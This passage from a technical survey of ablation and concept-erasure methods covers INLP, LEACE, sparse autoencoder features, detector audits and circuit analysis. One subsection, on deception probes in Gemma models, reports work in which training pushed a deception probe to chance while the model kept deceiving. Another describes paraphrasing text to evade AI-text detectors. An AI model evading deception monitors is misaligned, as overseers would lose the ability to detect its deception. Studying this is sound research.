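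Amnesic probing applies such an erasure inside a running network to test whether the network uses the property. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used it in *Amnesic Probing* to test how erasing a property affects BERT's ability to predict words. They compared each erasure with deleting the same number of random directions. As another control, they supplied the correct labels for the erased property and retrained the output layer to see whether accuracy recovered.

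When BERT could see the word it had to predict, it was right 94% of the time. Erasing information about broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, meant removing 264 directions and lowered accuracy to 61.9%. Removing random directions instead lowered it to 89.7%. Erasing information about where phrases begin left accuracy at 94.2%, although a probe could read this property with 85% accuracy. A network can therefore contain information that a probe can read but that the network doesn't use from that point on.

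Later layers can also restore an erased property. When Elazar and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from any one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. INLP removes only what a linear classifier can detect, and later layers can convert other traces of the property into a linear form.

### The reversal on Parity and S₃

Jiang used INLP to repeat the ablations, deleting up to 100 directions from each small network and measuring

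relative loss = (intact accuracy − accuracy after deletion) / (intact accuracy − chance)

A loss of 1 means the network performs at chance. On Parity and S₃, deleting a single direction had caused a loss of at most 0.049. Deleting the INLP directions caused a loss of between 0.78 and 0.98 in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, while deleting the same number of random directions caused a loss of at most 0.039. These networks therefore depend heavily on the directions that carry the property, even though deleting a single direction had suggested that they didn't use it.

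| Task and network | Directions deleted (average) | New probe's accuracy (chance) | Relative loss | Loss with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 51.7% (50%) | 0.972 | 0.000 |
| Parity, LSTM | 100 | 85.9% (50%) | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 51.2% (50%) | 0.464 | 0.000 |
| S₃, Mamba-2 | 77 | 18.4% (16.7%) | 0.981 | 0.021 |
| S₃, LSTM | 100 | 56.1% (16.7%) | 0.925 | 0.000 |

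The Mamba-2 results are the most convincing, because new probes fell almost to chance. In seven of the ten combinations, at least one network reached the limit of 100 directions before that happened. The LSTM lost nearly all its ability to do Parity, yet a new probe still read the answer 85.9% of the time. Under the refit check, this shows that the LSTM needs those directions, but not that it would fail without the property.

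Deleting random directions is also a weak comparison here, because deleting 100 random directions out of 128 leaves, on average, 22% of the signal along any given direction, with its sign unchanged. That may be enough to distinguish odd from even clearly.

The Dyck task has eleven possible answers, and deleting many random directions does serious damage. INLP deleted 100 directions in every Dyck network, so Jiang also compared the losses at 32 directions, a quarter of the layer's dimensions.

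| Dyck network | 32 INLP directions | 32 random | 100 INLP directions | 100 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.829 | 0.038 | 0.932 | 0.586 |
| Mamba | 0.564 | 0.032 | 0.699 | 0.307 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.672 | 0.010 | 0.850 | 0.354 |
| LSTM | 0.571 | 0.281 | 0.857 | 0.631 |
| GRU | 0.726 | 0.140 | 0.904 | 0.641 |

At 32 directions, the transformer and the two Mamba models depend on the INLP directions far more than on random ones. The evidence is weaker for the LSTM and the GRU because deleting 32 random directions also damages them noticeably.

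The reversal also appeared in larger pretrained models that Jiang fine-tuned on Parity. Deleting up to 256 of 768 directions reduced performance by 0.71 in Pythia-160M and 0.89 in Mamba-130M, while deleting random directions reduced it by only 0.024 and 0.013. But the erasure was usually incomplete. Across both models and two tasks, new probes fell to chance in only 4 of 16 fine-tuned networks.

In one small Mamba network, INLP removed 23 directions from the last layer to erase Parity. A new probe then scored only 51.4%, yet the network still solved the task. Little follows that layer except the final normalisation and the output weights, so the network may use a nonlinear trace that normalisation makes readable, or a signal too faint for the probe to find. Even if a network stays accurate after a complete linear erasure, that doesn't prove it can do without the erased property.

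### Erasing a property in one step

INLP needs many rounds because it deletes the directions that probes use, rather than the direction between the class averages. Mean projection deletes the direction between the averages. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one such projection hid gender in word vectors from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP.

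*LEACE* (2023) explains why one step can be enough. It proves that no linear predictor can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation vector. This holds for any convex loss, including the one logistic regression minimises. If the averages are equal, a linear score also has the same average in every class. Replacing the scores in each class with that average never increases a convex loss, so the predictor can't achieve a lower loss than a constant guess.

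Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the linear edit (with a constant shift allowed) that changes the activations least in mean squared distance. It rescales the data to have equal variance in every direction, removes the directions correlated with the property, and reverses the rescaling. For two classes, let δ be the difference between the class averages, μ the overall average and w the best linear probe's direction, calculated as the inverse covariance matrix times δ. The three methods are then

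deleting the probe's direction: h′ = h − [(w·h)/(w·w)] w

mean projection: h′ = h − [(δ·h)/(δ·δ)] δ

LEACE: h′ = h − [(w·(h − μ))/(w·δ)] δ

LEACE measures the property along the probe's direction but subtracts it along the line between the two class averages. In the example with two unequal cues, both mean projection and LEACE remove all information about the class. The average squared change is 4.5 for mean projection and 3.6 for LEACE.

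Smaller edits make amnesic probing easier to interpret. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the BERT experiments. The table shows word-prediction accuracy, which was 94.1% in the intact model.

| Erased property | INLP | Random, as many as INLP | LEACE | Random, as many as LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
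| Grammatical role | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Detailed part of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Broad part of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

For two of the three properties, INLP did less damage than random deletion. To erase detailed parts of speech, it used 765 projections in a space of 768 dimensions, which left room for hardly any other information. LEACE needed to delete only 45 directions, and this had a clearly larger effect than deleting 45 random ones. The experiments therefore support the claim that BERT uses these properties, but the large drops under INLP greatly exaggerate how much it uses them.

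LEACE also applies its erasure at every layer in turn to stop later layers from restoring a property, fitting each erasure to activations that the earlier ones have already changed. Erasing parts of speech this way raised the prediction loss of LLaMA 7B, a language model, from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Random erasure left it at 0.69.

### What linear erasure can leave behind

LEACE guarantees equal averages only on the data used to fit it. In their language experiment, Punglia and colleagues found ten directions using competition problems but tested the probes on grade-school problems. Ten directions can contain all the differences between eleven averages, so removing them should make linear probes fail on the competition problems. But the averages for the grade-school problems presumably differed along other directions too.

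Nonlinear probes can also recover information that linear probes no longer detect. After INLP reduced the linear classifier's accuracy to 49.3% on the gendered word vectors, a small neural network still reached 85.0%. Newer methods aim to block nonlinear probes as well. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), three families of nonlinear probe predicted gender from edited biographies with accuracy only 0.6 to 3.1 points above always guessing the majority class. This is much stronger protection, though a different kind of probe might still recover gender.

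Erasure can also leave information behind when two properties are correlated. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, studied chest X-rays in which chest tubes are strongly associated with a collapsed lung. After they used LEACE to erase the tube from the images' activations, a classifier could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. LEACE equalises the average activations of patients with and without tubes overall, but not within each diagnosis.

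He and colleagues prove that no edit can do both while preserving a linear signal for the diagnosis. If tubes made no difference within each diagnosis, the averages for patients with and without tubes would both be mixtures of the two diagnosis averages, but in different proportions. These mixtures can be equal only if the two diagnosis averages are equal.

Erasing the tube can therefore damage a collapsed-lung detector that never used the tube. Deleting a probe's direction has a similar weakness. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) found that probes put weight on features other than their target, even in a setup designed to favour the target.

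### When the detector is itself a probe

Deleting the direction of a linear probe on stored activations always disables the probe, because every input then gets the same score, the bias b. The direction is therefore necessary by construction, even for the probe on frozen BERT, which loses almost no performance when a few dozen neurons are removed. Training a new probe tests only whether the activations could support a replacement detector, while amnesic probing tests whether the underlying network uses the evidence.

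Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, examined probes that detect when Gemma 3 language models are following instructions to deceive. Probes limited to the one direction in which the activations vary most had AUCs between 0.61 and 0.80, while probes limited to the top five such directions had AUCs of at least 0.91 in all four model sizes. This shows that the direction of greatest variation is not the best one for detecting deception. It doesn't show, as Kumar concludes, that deception isn't encoded in a single direction, because a linear probe that combines five directions still scores inputs along one direction in the full space.

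Testing probes on other kinds of deception provides better evidence for several directions. In the largest model, a probe trained on deliberately false answers had an AUC of 1.00 on similar examples but 0.15 on answers that contradicted the model's beliefs. A probe trained on those answers detected them perfectly. Disabling one deception detector may therefore leave detectors for other kinds of deception unaffected.

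The number of directions an erasure needs also depends heavily on the method. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) studied detectors of whether a language model's answer is correct. It used RLACE, an earlier method that searches for the projection that most impairs linear classifiers. Removing one direction with RLACE lowered AUC from between 0.77 and 0.94 to about 0.5 in all five models. After 32 rounds of INLP, AUC was still between 0.58 and 0.75. Needing many rounds of INLP is therefore not evidence that a detector's information occupies many independent directions.

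The refit check also matters when a network learns to evade its detector. Kumar describes earlier work in which training reduced a deception probe's scores to chance while the model kept producing deceptive outputs. That work evaluated only the targeted probe, and Kumar notes that nobody had tested whether a newly trained probe could recover the signal.

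## Are sparse autoencoder features individually necessary?

Deleting a probe's direction targets one property, but training the probe requires labelled examples of that property. A sparse autoencoder finds a dictionary of directions, called features, without labels, and researchers hope that each will match one concept. In practice, one concept is often split across several features, so deleting one feature may not completely remove that piece of a detector's evidence. Even a feature that clearly contributes to the detector's score can be unnecessary for its decision.

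### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites activations

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on the 512 neurons in the MLP layer of a small language model. Single neurons in such models are hard to interpret. One responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, so deleting it would damage several unrelated concepts a little. The autoencoder rewrites the vector of activations x as

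x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ

where b is a constant, dᵢ is the fixed direction of feature i, and fᵢ(x) is how active that feature is on this input. An encoder computes each fᵢ(x) as a weighted sum of the activations and sets negative results to zero. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus an L1 penalty on the feature activations, so only a few features are active at once.

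The sparsity penalty gives some reason to expect one feature per concept. A concept may add a vector that changes the activations of hundreds of neurons. A single feature pointing along that vector incurs a smaller penalty than several features in different directions that add up to it. Deleting that single feature would then remove the concept from all those neurons at once. But training optimizes only for accurate reconstruction and a low penalty, and doesn't consider which evidence the detector uses.

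### Feature splitting

The number of features for a concept depends on the size of the dictionary. In a dictionary of 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. In a dictionary of 4,096, they found three. One was active mainly on letters, another on digits, and the third on base64 strings that encode ordinary text. A dictionary of 16,384 had many more base64 features. Another of their dictionaries had over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts.

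Feature splitting makes each feature less important on average, even when no two features carry the same evidence on the same input. Suppose a concept splits into ten features, each active on a different tenth of the inputs that contain the concept. Each feature may be necessary wherever it is active. But if half of all inputs contain the concept, deleting one feature can lower accuracy by at most five percentage points. These ten losses add up to the loss from deleting all ten features together, unlike the losses in the nine-cue detector.

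### Feature absorption

Splitting can produce features that are easy to recognise, such as one for words beginning with a capital L and one for words beginning with a small l. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports this pair in an autoencoder for the language model Gemma-2-2B, along with a less visible problem. In another autoencoder for the same model, feature 6510 appears to detect words that start with S. It is active on most of them but not on "short", although a linear probe detects the first letter of "short" and the model can name it.

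On the word "short", feature 1085 is active instead of feature 6510. Feature 1085 responds to variants of "short", and its direction also points slightly towards "starts with S". It is only about a fifth as aligned with that direction as feature 6510, but it is about five times as active, so it adds a similar amount of the S signal. Deleting it damaged the model's spelling of "short" far more than deleting any other feature did. After Chanin and colleagues removed the S component from feature 1085, deleting the rest of the feature had no significant effect.

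This happens because of the sparsity penalty. Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for "short", at right angles and each of length 1. The word "short" produces p + c. Two separate features reconstruct it with activations of 1 each, for a penalty of 2. One feature pointing along p + c reconstructs it equally well with an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. The general S feature can stay inactive on "short" if its encoder gives c a negative weight. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the pattern in an autoencoder with four features, but only when one concept never occurred without another.

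Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when the opposite happens and a general feature replaces the specific ones. Suppose k related concepts are active at once, each with the direction v + αrᵢ, where v is shared, rᵢ belongs to that concept alone, and all these vectors have length 1 and are at right angles. If every active feature costs λ, then

- k specific features cost λk and leave no error
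- one general feature along v costs λ and leaves an error of α²k

The general feature gives a lower training loss when λ is greater than α²k/(k − 1). With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two active concepts and 0.33 for four. With only one active concept, the general feature can never give a lower loss, which fits the case of "short". Zhang and colleagues trained autoencoders on artificial data in 16 settings. In 12 of them, the autoencoders switched close to the predicted threshold. In the other four, they kept a general feature alongside specific ones.

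Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. They counted a case only when the main features were completely inactive and one other feature clearly had the largest effect, so they probably undercounted. *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes a later version of the test that also detects partial absorption, in which the general feature is active but weaker than usual. Two features then carry the same concept on the same input, and the decision may stay the same if either one is removed. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) presents a training method that reduces absorption by disrupting the patterns of words that occur together.

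Results from a standard set of classification tasks also suggest that one feature is rarely enough. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), probes using only the best feature were 73–76% accurate, compared with 87.5% for probes using five features and 94.6% for probes using fifty. Some of the extra features may carry separate cues rather than fragments of one concept.

### Why measure from the reconstruction?

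To delete a feature, a researcher encodes the activations, sets the feature to zero, decodes the result and lets the network continue. Decoding is never perfect, so this changes the score even if the researcher deletes nothing. The total drop therefore has two parts:

total drop = (intact score − score from the full reconstruction) + (score from the full reconstruction − score without the feature)

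Replacing a model's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction that omits one feature can lower the logit through both reconstruction error and the loss of the feature. If the intact logit is 10.0, the full reconstruction gives 9.6 and the reconstruction without the feature gives 9.5, then reconstruction error accounts for 0.4 of the total drop of 0.5, and the feature accounts for only 0.1.

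Another solution is to add the original reconstruction error back after the deletion, as Chanin and colleagues do. The edited activation is then exactly x − fᵢ(x)dᵢ. For a linear score, both methods give the same drop. In a nonlinear network they can differ, partly because the restored error may contain evidence that the autoencoder failed to capture.

### An aircraft classifier

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested single features in an image classifier that distinguishes 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. The classifier's last stage represents each image as a vector of 768 numbers at each of 49 locations. Sharma trained an autoencoder with 8,192 features on these vectors and picked eight features that seemed to match visible parts, such as landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. Sharma tested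 each feature on the 50 image patches where it was most active.

Sharma deleted each feature at its strongest location, then at all 49 locations, and measured the drop relative to the reconstruction. In separate tests, Sharma blurred the matching part of the photograph.

| Intervention | Drop in true-class logit | Drop in margin | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature deleted at its strongest location | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0% |
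| Feature deleted at all locations | 0.098 | 0.113 | 0% |
| Random feature deleted at all locations | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0% |
| Strongest location blurred | 0.478 | 0.623 | 1.5% |
| 3 × 3 block around it blurred | 4.503 | 4.909 | 22.0% |
| Random 3 × 3 block blurred | 1.074 | 1.106 | 4.5% |

Editing a feature at a single location has a tiny effect largely because the classifier averages all 49 locations before it decides, so the edit changes the average by only 1/49 of the edit's size. Deleting the feature at all 49 is a fairer test, but even then the largest drop in the true-class logit was 0.237, for a feature active on the wings and engines of Boeing 747s.

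Deleting random features had almost no effect, but this is a weak comparison because most of the 8,192 features are probably inactive on any given image, and deleting an inactive feature changes nothing. Random features that were as active as the tested ones would have made a better control.

The intact margins were probably large too, because blurring a 3 × 3 block lowered the margin by 4.9 on average but left 78% of the decisions unchanged. A drop of 0.113 could therefore change only very close decisions. If the effects of features added up, matching the blur would take about 43 such features.

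Sharma concludes that the classifier spreads its evidence over many features and locations. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't delete features in groups. The eight features were also chosen for their appearance rather than their effect on the score, so another feature might matter much more.

### Single words and groups of features

Deletion experiments in language models give clearer evidence that single features affect scores. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines features that respond to one word and its variants. Deleting one significantly lowered the model's logit for that word in 178 of 208 combinations of model, autoencoder and layer.

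Cho and colleagues call this necessity, but many of the effects are small. Only 13% of the features for ordinary nouns changed the logit by more than 0.1, compared with 58% of those for numbers. Whether a feature is necessary also depends partly on the autoencoder that defined it. With LlamaScope, a public family of autoencoders for Llama models, the word returned to within a factor of two of its original rank among the model's predictions 96–98% of the time. Cho and colleagues suspect that the training recipe causes the difference, since changing the activation function alone didn't explain it.

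Small groups of features can matter far more than single features. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) tested tasks that a language model learns from examples in its prompt. Deleting nine selected features together, with the reconstruction error added back, lowered accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%. Deleting equally large sets of similarly active features left accuracy at 93.6% on average. The losses ranged from 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points across tasks and autoencoders. These results show that some groups are necessary, but not how much each feature contributes.

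### AI-text detectors built from features

In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) built detectors that use sparse autoencoder features directly as inputs. They ran each text through Gemma-2-2B and applied an autoencoder with 16,384 features at each of four layers. They kept each feature's highest activation in the text. A second language model wrote a short description of each feature. Some versions of the detector excluded features whose descriptions predicted their activity poorly.

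The final step is a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which Dugan and colleagues set so that roughly 30 to 100 features contribute to a typical verdict. If hᵢ is the highest activation of feature i and wᵢ its weight, the score in log-odds is

s = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₘhₘ

A feature's importance is the change in s when hᵢ is set to zero, which is exactly wᵢhᵢ. This value does not depend on which other features are present. Computing it requires no reconstruction baseline, because the detector uses the encoder's output without decoding it.

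An exact contribution can still be unnecessary if it is smaller than the margin. In one of the paper's examples, a peer review written by GPT-4o has a score of +1.55, which corresponds to an 82% probability of being AI-written. The largest contribution is +0.27, from a feature for words like "innovative". Without it, the score is +1.28 and the probability is still 78%. Reversing the verdict would take about ten deletions, even if the largest contributions were deleted first.

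Another example, a medical text written by Llama 3, has a score of +2.14. One feature, which responds to stock phrases that language models use when they decline personal questions, contributes +2.10 of that. Deleting it leaves +0.04, so the verdict is still "AI". A feature can therefore account for 98% of the net score without being necessary. The remaining features together point towards a human author here, and only the constant b keeps the score above zero.

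The importance scores apply to the new detector, which is a logistic regression. Dugan and colleagues derived one version of it from a Gemma model they had fine-tuned to detect AI text, but zeroing a feature in the regression doesn't change the Gemma model. The fine-tuned model might depend on the same feature more, less or not at all.

### Removing a feature from the text

Dugan and colleagues also tested whether the importance scores predict the effect of changing the text itself. They took 500 human and 500 AI documents from each of two datasets, one of peer reviews and one of general text, and chose up to 50 active features for each document. They gave a language model one feature's description at a time and asked it to paraphrase the document to remove only that feature. They then compared each feature's average importance with the average change in the score after paraphrasing.

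The rank correlation was between 0.69 and 0.81 for the peer reviews and between 0.36 and 0.62 for general text, depending on the detector. Part of the difference comes from how well the paraphrases worked. In the peer reviews, they changed the targeted feature by 0.41 to 0.74 of its typical activation, and other active features by 0.07 to 0.19. They were less selective in general text, where with one detector the targeted feature changed by 0.25 and the others by 0.22. Many common features in general text respond to punctuation or the ends of sentences, which a paraphrase can rarely remove.

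Features are also hard to remove because the detector uses only each feature's highest activation in a document, so when one occurrence is deleted, another can replace it. If a feature's two strongest activations are 5.0 and 4.8, removing the phrase that produced the 5.0 lowers the feature's contribution by just 4%.

A rank correlation shows that more important features tend to have larger effects, but it doesn't show that the effects match in size. Paraphrasing often changed the score much more than deletion. For a feature that responds to capitalised words in general text, deletion lowered the score by 0.229 and paraphrasing lowered it by 1.60. A paraphrase alters every feature that depends on the changed words, including any other features that represent the same concept. It can also introduce patterns typical of the paraphrasing model's writing.

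Removing several features together was more effective. Dugan and colleagues gave the language model a list of the ten features that pushed hardest towards each verdict, then repeated the process up to three times with an updated list. In one set of tests on peer reviews, this made two of the three detectors misclassify 60% and 97% of the AI texts they had previously caught, but the third misclassified only 22%. They attribute the lower rate to the third detector's evidence being spread over about 150 features, too many for a list of ten to cover.

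### Does a deepfake detector need only a few features?

Sahoo and Junkin (2025), in *The Deepfake Detective*, studied a detector of fake faces built on the vision-language model Qwen2-VL-2B. They report that only a small subset of features is needed to represent the essential information, which seems to count against redundancy. In each layer, about 10% to 30% of the autoencoder's features were ever active. Over 80% had a correlation weaker than 0.2 with the strength of artificial defects such as blurring and warping, while a few hundred of the 16,384 had a correlation stronger than 0.5.

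These counts reflect the autoencoder more than the detector. Sahoo and Junkin trained it on activations from only 500 images. If each image supplies one vector, 500 directions can reconstruct all the vectors perfectly, however many directions the detector uses. The sparsity penalty also pushes most features towards zero. A feature that closely tracks blurring may still have no effect on the detector's decision.

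Two of the experiments intervene in the network. One changed the output of whole attention and MLP blocks, and changes to the earliest blocks affected the logits most. The other pushed the activations along directions built from selected features. Pushing one way raised accuracy and pushing the other way lowered it, which is evidence that these directions can influence the verdict.

Neither experiment deletes a feature, so neither tests whether any feature is necessary. They also don't measure accuracy with only a few features left intact, so they don't show that a few are sufficient.

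## What may an auditor conclude when a deletion changes nothing?

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chest X-ray detector relies on the text that hospitals stamp on their images. The auditor deletes an attention head that attends to the text and sees no change in the diagnoses. This result alone can't show that the detector ignores the text. The head may be redundant, in which case the detector still relies on the text, or it may be irrelevant to the decision. The deletion may also have been unable to affect the outcome the auditor measured, or the auditor may have tested too few images to notice a real effect.

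### Could the test have found an effect?

If none of n decisions changes, the true rate of change could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. With 200 images, the limit is 1.5%. But this count should include only images that contain the cue being tested. If the cue is text and ten of the 200 images contain it, the exact limit for images with text is 26%.

A non-significant difference between two groups has the same weakness. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which measures what language models can report about their own computation, uses an equivalence test instead. This tests whether an effect is smaller than a chosen margin, and the paper reports the smallest margin that passes. For an estimated difference d with standard error SE, that margin at the 5% level is

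|d| + 1.645 × SE

An auditor can report this figure and let readers judge whether an effect of that size would matter.

A larger sample doesn't help if the deletion cannot produce the effect, so the auditor also needs a positive control, meaning an intervention that ought to work. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows why in a test of sparse autoencoder features in Pythia language models. Each feature was labelled with a next word that often follows when the feature is active. A deletion supported the label if it harmed predictions of that word significantly more than other predictions. This happened for 45% of 405 features, compared with 0.5% of equally active features with other labels.

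The remaining 55% might have the wrong labels, or the test might have missed their effects. To find out, the study deleted directions that should strongly affect the word, which it calculated from gradients. In the smaller of two Pythia models, the test detected 90% of these directions. In the larger model, deleting them often had the wrong effect, so a feature's failure there is weak evidence against its label. Switching features on where they are normally silent supported 65% of the labels, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests. A feature that fails a deletion test may therefore still affect the model.

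### Text on chest X-rays

Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, ran almost exactly the auditor's experiment. They gave 200 chest X-rays to a vision transformer trained on ordinary photographs, and head 10 in layer 8 stood out. On one X-ray, it put 34.6% of its attention on a single patch in the top-left corner, which contained text. The highest figure for any other head was 12.4%. On 123 of the 200 X-rays, the head attended more than twice as much to that corner as to the centre. When the researchers painted over the corner with texture like the surrounding tissue, the head's attention to the lungs rose by an average of 52% in those 123 images and stayed about the same in the other 77.

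They then deleted the head from a public classifier of the same design that other developers had fine-tuned to choose among five diagnoses. In another test, they deleted that head and two others.

| Heads deleted | Diagnoses changed, all 200 images | 123 images where the head attends to the corner | Other 77 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 10 | 5.0% | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| The same head and two others | 10.0% | 9.8% | 11.7% |

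(The two group figures in the last row imply 21 changed diagnoses, or 10.5%.)

Muhumuza and Kalenzi infer that the network encodes the text redundantly, in more parts than they found. They argue that the signal can't be weak, because painting over the text had a clear effect. But they measured that effect on the head's attention and didn't report whether any diagnosis changed. A head can attend to a corner without influencing the output, so the data are equally consistent with a classifier that doesn't use the text.

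It is also doubtful that the two additional heads carry the cue. Muhumuza and Kalenzi chose them because their attention was concentrated on few patches, but did not show that those patches contained text. Neither head put more than about 9% of its attention on any one patch. Muhumuza and Kalenzi also identified all three heads in the original model, not in the classifier they deleted them from. In a version they fine-tuned themselves, the first head still behaved the same way on 121 of the 123 images, so it may well have done so in the public classifier too.

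The deletions changed some diagnoses, about equally often in both groups of images. General damage would produce this pattern, and deleting any three heads might have caused as much, but no test deleted random heads. The sample is also too small to rule out an effect specific to the text. After the three-head deletion, the share of diagnoses that changed was 1.9 percentage points lower in the corner group than in the other, with a 95% interval from about 11 points lower to 7 points higher. The equivalence margin is 9.4 points, nearly as large as the overall share of diagnoses that changed.

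### Measuring the effect of the cue

Running the classifier on the painted-over images would help to decide between redundancy and irrelevance. Let

cue effect = score with the text − score with the text painted over

If the cue effect is near zero in the intact detector, the detector doesn't use the text on these images, even if its heads attend to it. If the cue effect is large, the auditor can delete a head and measure the effect again. Damage that shifts both scores equally cancels out, so a smaller cue effect suggests the head carried some of the cue.

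Suppose four heads each add 0.5 to the score when text is present, the rest of the image contributes −1, and the threshold is zero. The score is 1 with the text and −1 without it, so the cue effect is 2 and the text determines the decision. Deleting one head lowers the score with text to 0.5, which leaves the decision unchanged but reduces the cue effect to 1.5. Deleting all four removes the cue effect and flips the decision.

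If deleting a head leaves a large cue effect unchanged, either the head carries none of the cue or a backup replaces it exactly. Deleting the head together with other parts can distinguish these cases, and conditional co-ablation can suggest which parts to delete with it.

The image edit needs its own control. When Muhumuza and Kalenzi first covered the text with flat grey, the head attended to the corner even more, because the grey patch itself stood out. An auditor should therefore also paint over a text-free area of the same size and check that the score barely changes.

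### Regulatory heads in a single-cell model

In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in individual cells. Kendiukhov used Geneformer's attention as a detector, although the model isn't a dedicated one. Other researchers had suppressed one gene at a time in cultured cells and recorded which other genes' activity changed. Kendiukhov predicted these changes from the attention between the suppressed gene and every other gene, with an average AUC of 0.704 over 280 suppressed genes.

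Kendiukhov ranked the model's 324 heads by how well their attention matched a database of known regulatory links between genes, then deleted heads from the top of the ranking.

| Heads deleted | Drop in AUC |
|---|---|
| Top 10 regulatory heads | 0.0000 |
| Top 20 regulatory heads | 0.0003 |
| Top 50 regulatory heads | 0.0021 |
| 10 random heads | 0.0029 |
| 20 random heads | 0.0071 |
| 50 random heads | 0.0002 |
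| All 18 heads in layer 14 | 0.0000 |

Only the drops for 10 and 20 random heads are statistically significant. Kendiukhov calls the pattern distributed redundancy and concludes that the regulatory heads matter less than random ones.

The random deletions only weakly support that comparison. Deleting 50 random heads did less damage than deleting 10, so the result probably depends on which heads were in each set. The tiny p-value for the 20 heads reflects consistency across suppressed genes, not across random sets. A comparison with random sets needs many of them. Jiang uses a permutation test with 500 random sets. In that test, N random sets can't give a p-value below 1/(N + 1), so an auditor needs at least 19 to reach 0.05.

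The exact zeros suggest that the intervention failed. Kendiukhov appears to have taken the score from the attention in layer 13, which a deletion in a later layer can't change. Deleting the MLP in layer 15 also had exactly zero effect, while deleting the one in layer 8 lowered the AUC by 0.005. Kendiukhov checked that the interventions changed the model's activations and final outputs, but those changes could all have occurred after layer 13. Attention in the late layers matches the regulatory database best, so many of the top-ranked heads may have had no way to affect the score, whereas roughly 70% of randomly chosen heads come before layer 13.

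Other results in the same study favour irrelevance. The variance of a gene's activity across cells, which can be computed without Geneformer, predicts with an AUC of 0.881 which genes will change. A predictor using three such statistics reached 0.895, and adding the attention scores lowered this by 0.0004. The attention scores probably predict the changes mainly because they reflect these statistics. If so, deleting heads that match known regulatory links would do little harm to the prediction even if no other head carried the same links. The score may still be redundant in a more general sense, since deleting 50 heads of either kind does it little harm. Kendiukhov acknowledges that the study has no decisive positive control.

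### Can several short accounts all be correct?

If an auditor finds a set of parts that produces the decision, many other sets may produce it too. In the nine-cue detector, for example, any three cues give more than 95% accuracy, and there are 84 ways to choose three.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the possible explanations of a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes the exclusive-or of two inputs. They found 85 circuits that each perform the task perfectly on their own. They then read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found an average of 536 consistent readings per circuit. In similar networks trained on various logic gates, the median number of explanations rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five.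 Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because less of the network was spare.

Researchers can't make a complete count in a large network, but they can find counterexamples. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for a small circuit that completes sentences with the right name, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections but share only 96, and both are 100% accurate. Across 20 searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

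An auditor who tests connections one at a time can wrongly dismiss a whole group. In one group of three, removing any one connection from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%, worse than guessing between the two names.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the different circuits are all active in normal operation. They show only that each circuit can perform the task when every other connection is set to zero, which never happens in normal use. A search over more than 32,000 connections could also assemble circuits that the intact model doesn't rely on, much as Drori's search found one for a nonsensical task.

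*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* avoids such a search by testing every subset of a small group. Three language models answered two-step questions, such as one that leads from the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris. For each question, the paper selected 12 neurons and patched in their activations from the question's first step, to see whether the model would say "France". Patching the full group changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it. These 17 included 13 of the 15 cases where the margin before patching was below 4 logits, but only 4 of the 13 with larger margins. Close decisions may therefore have more alternative explanations, though the paper chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results.

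### Consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested circuits for two more properties that an auditor might expect, consistency and specificity. A circuit is consistent if it uses mostly the same parts on every example of a task, and specific if it matters more for its own task than for others.

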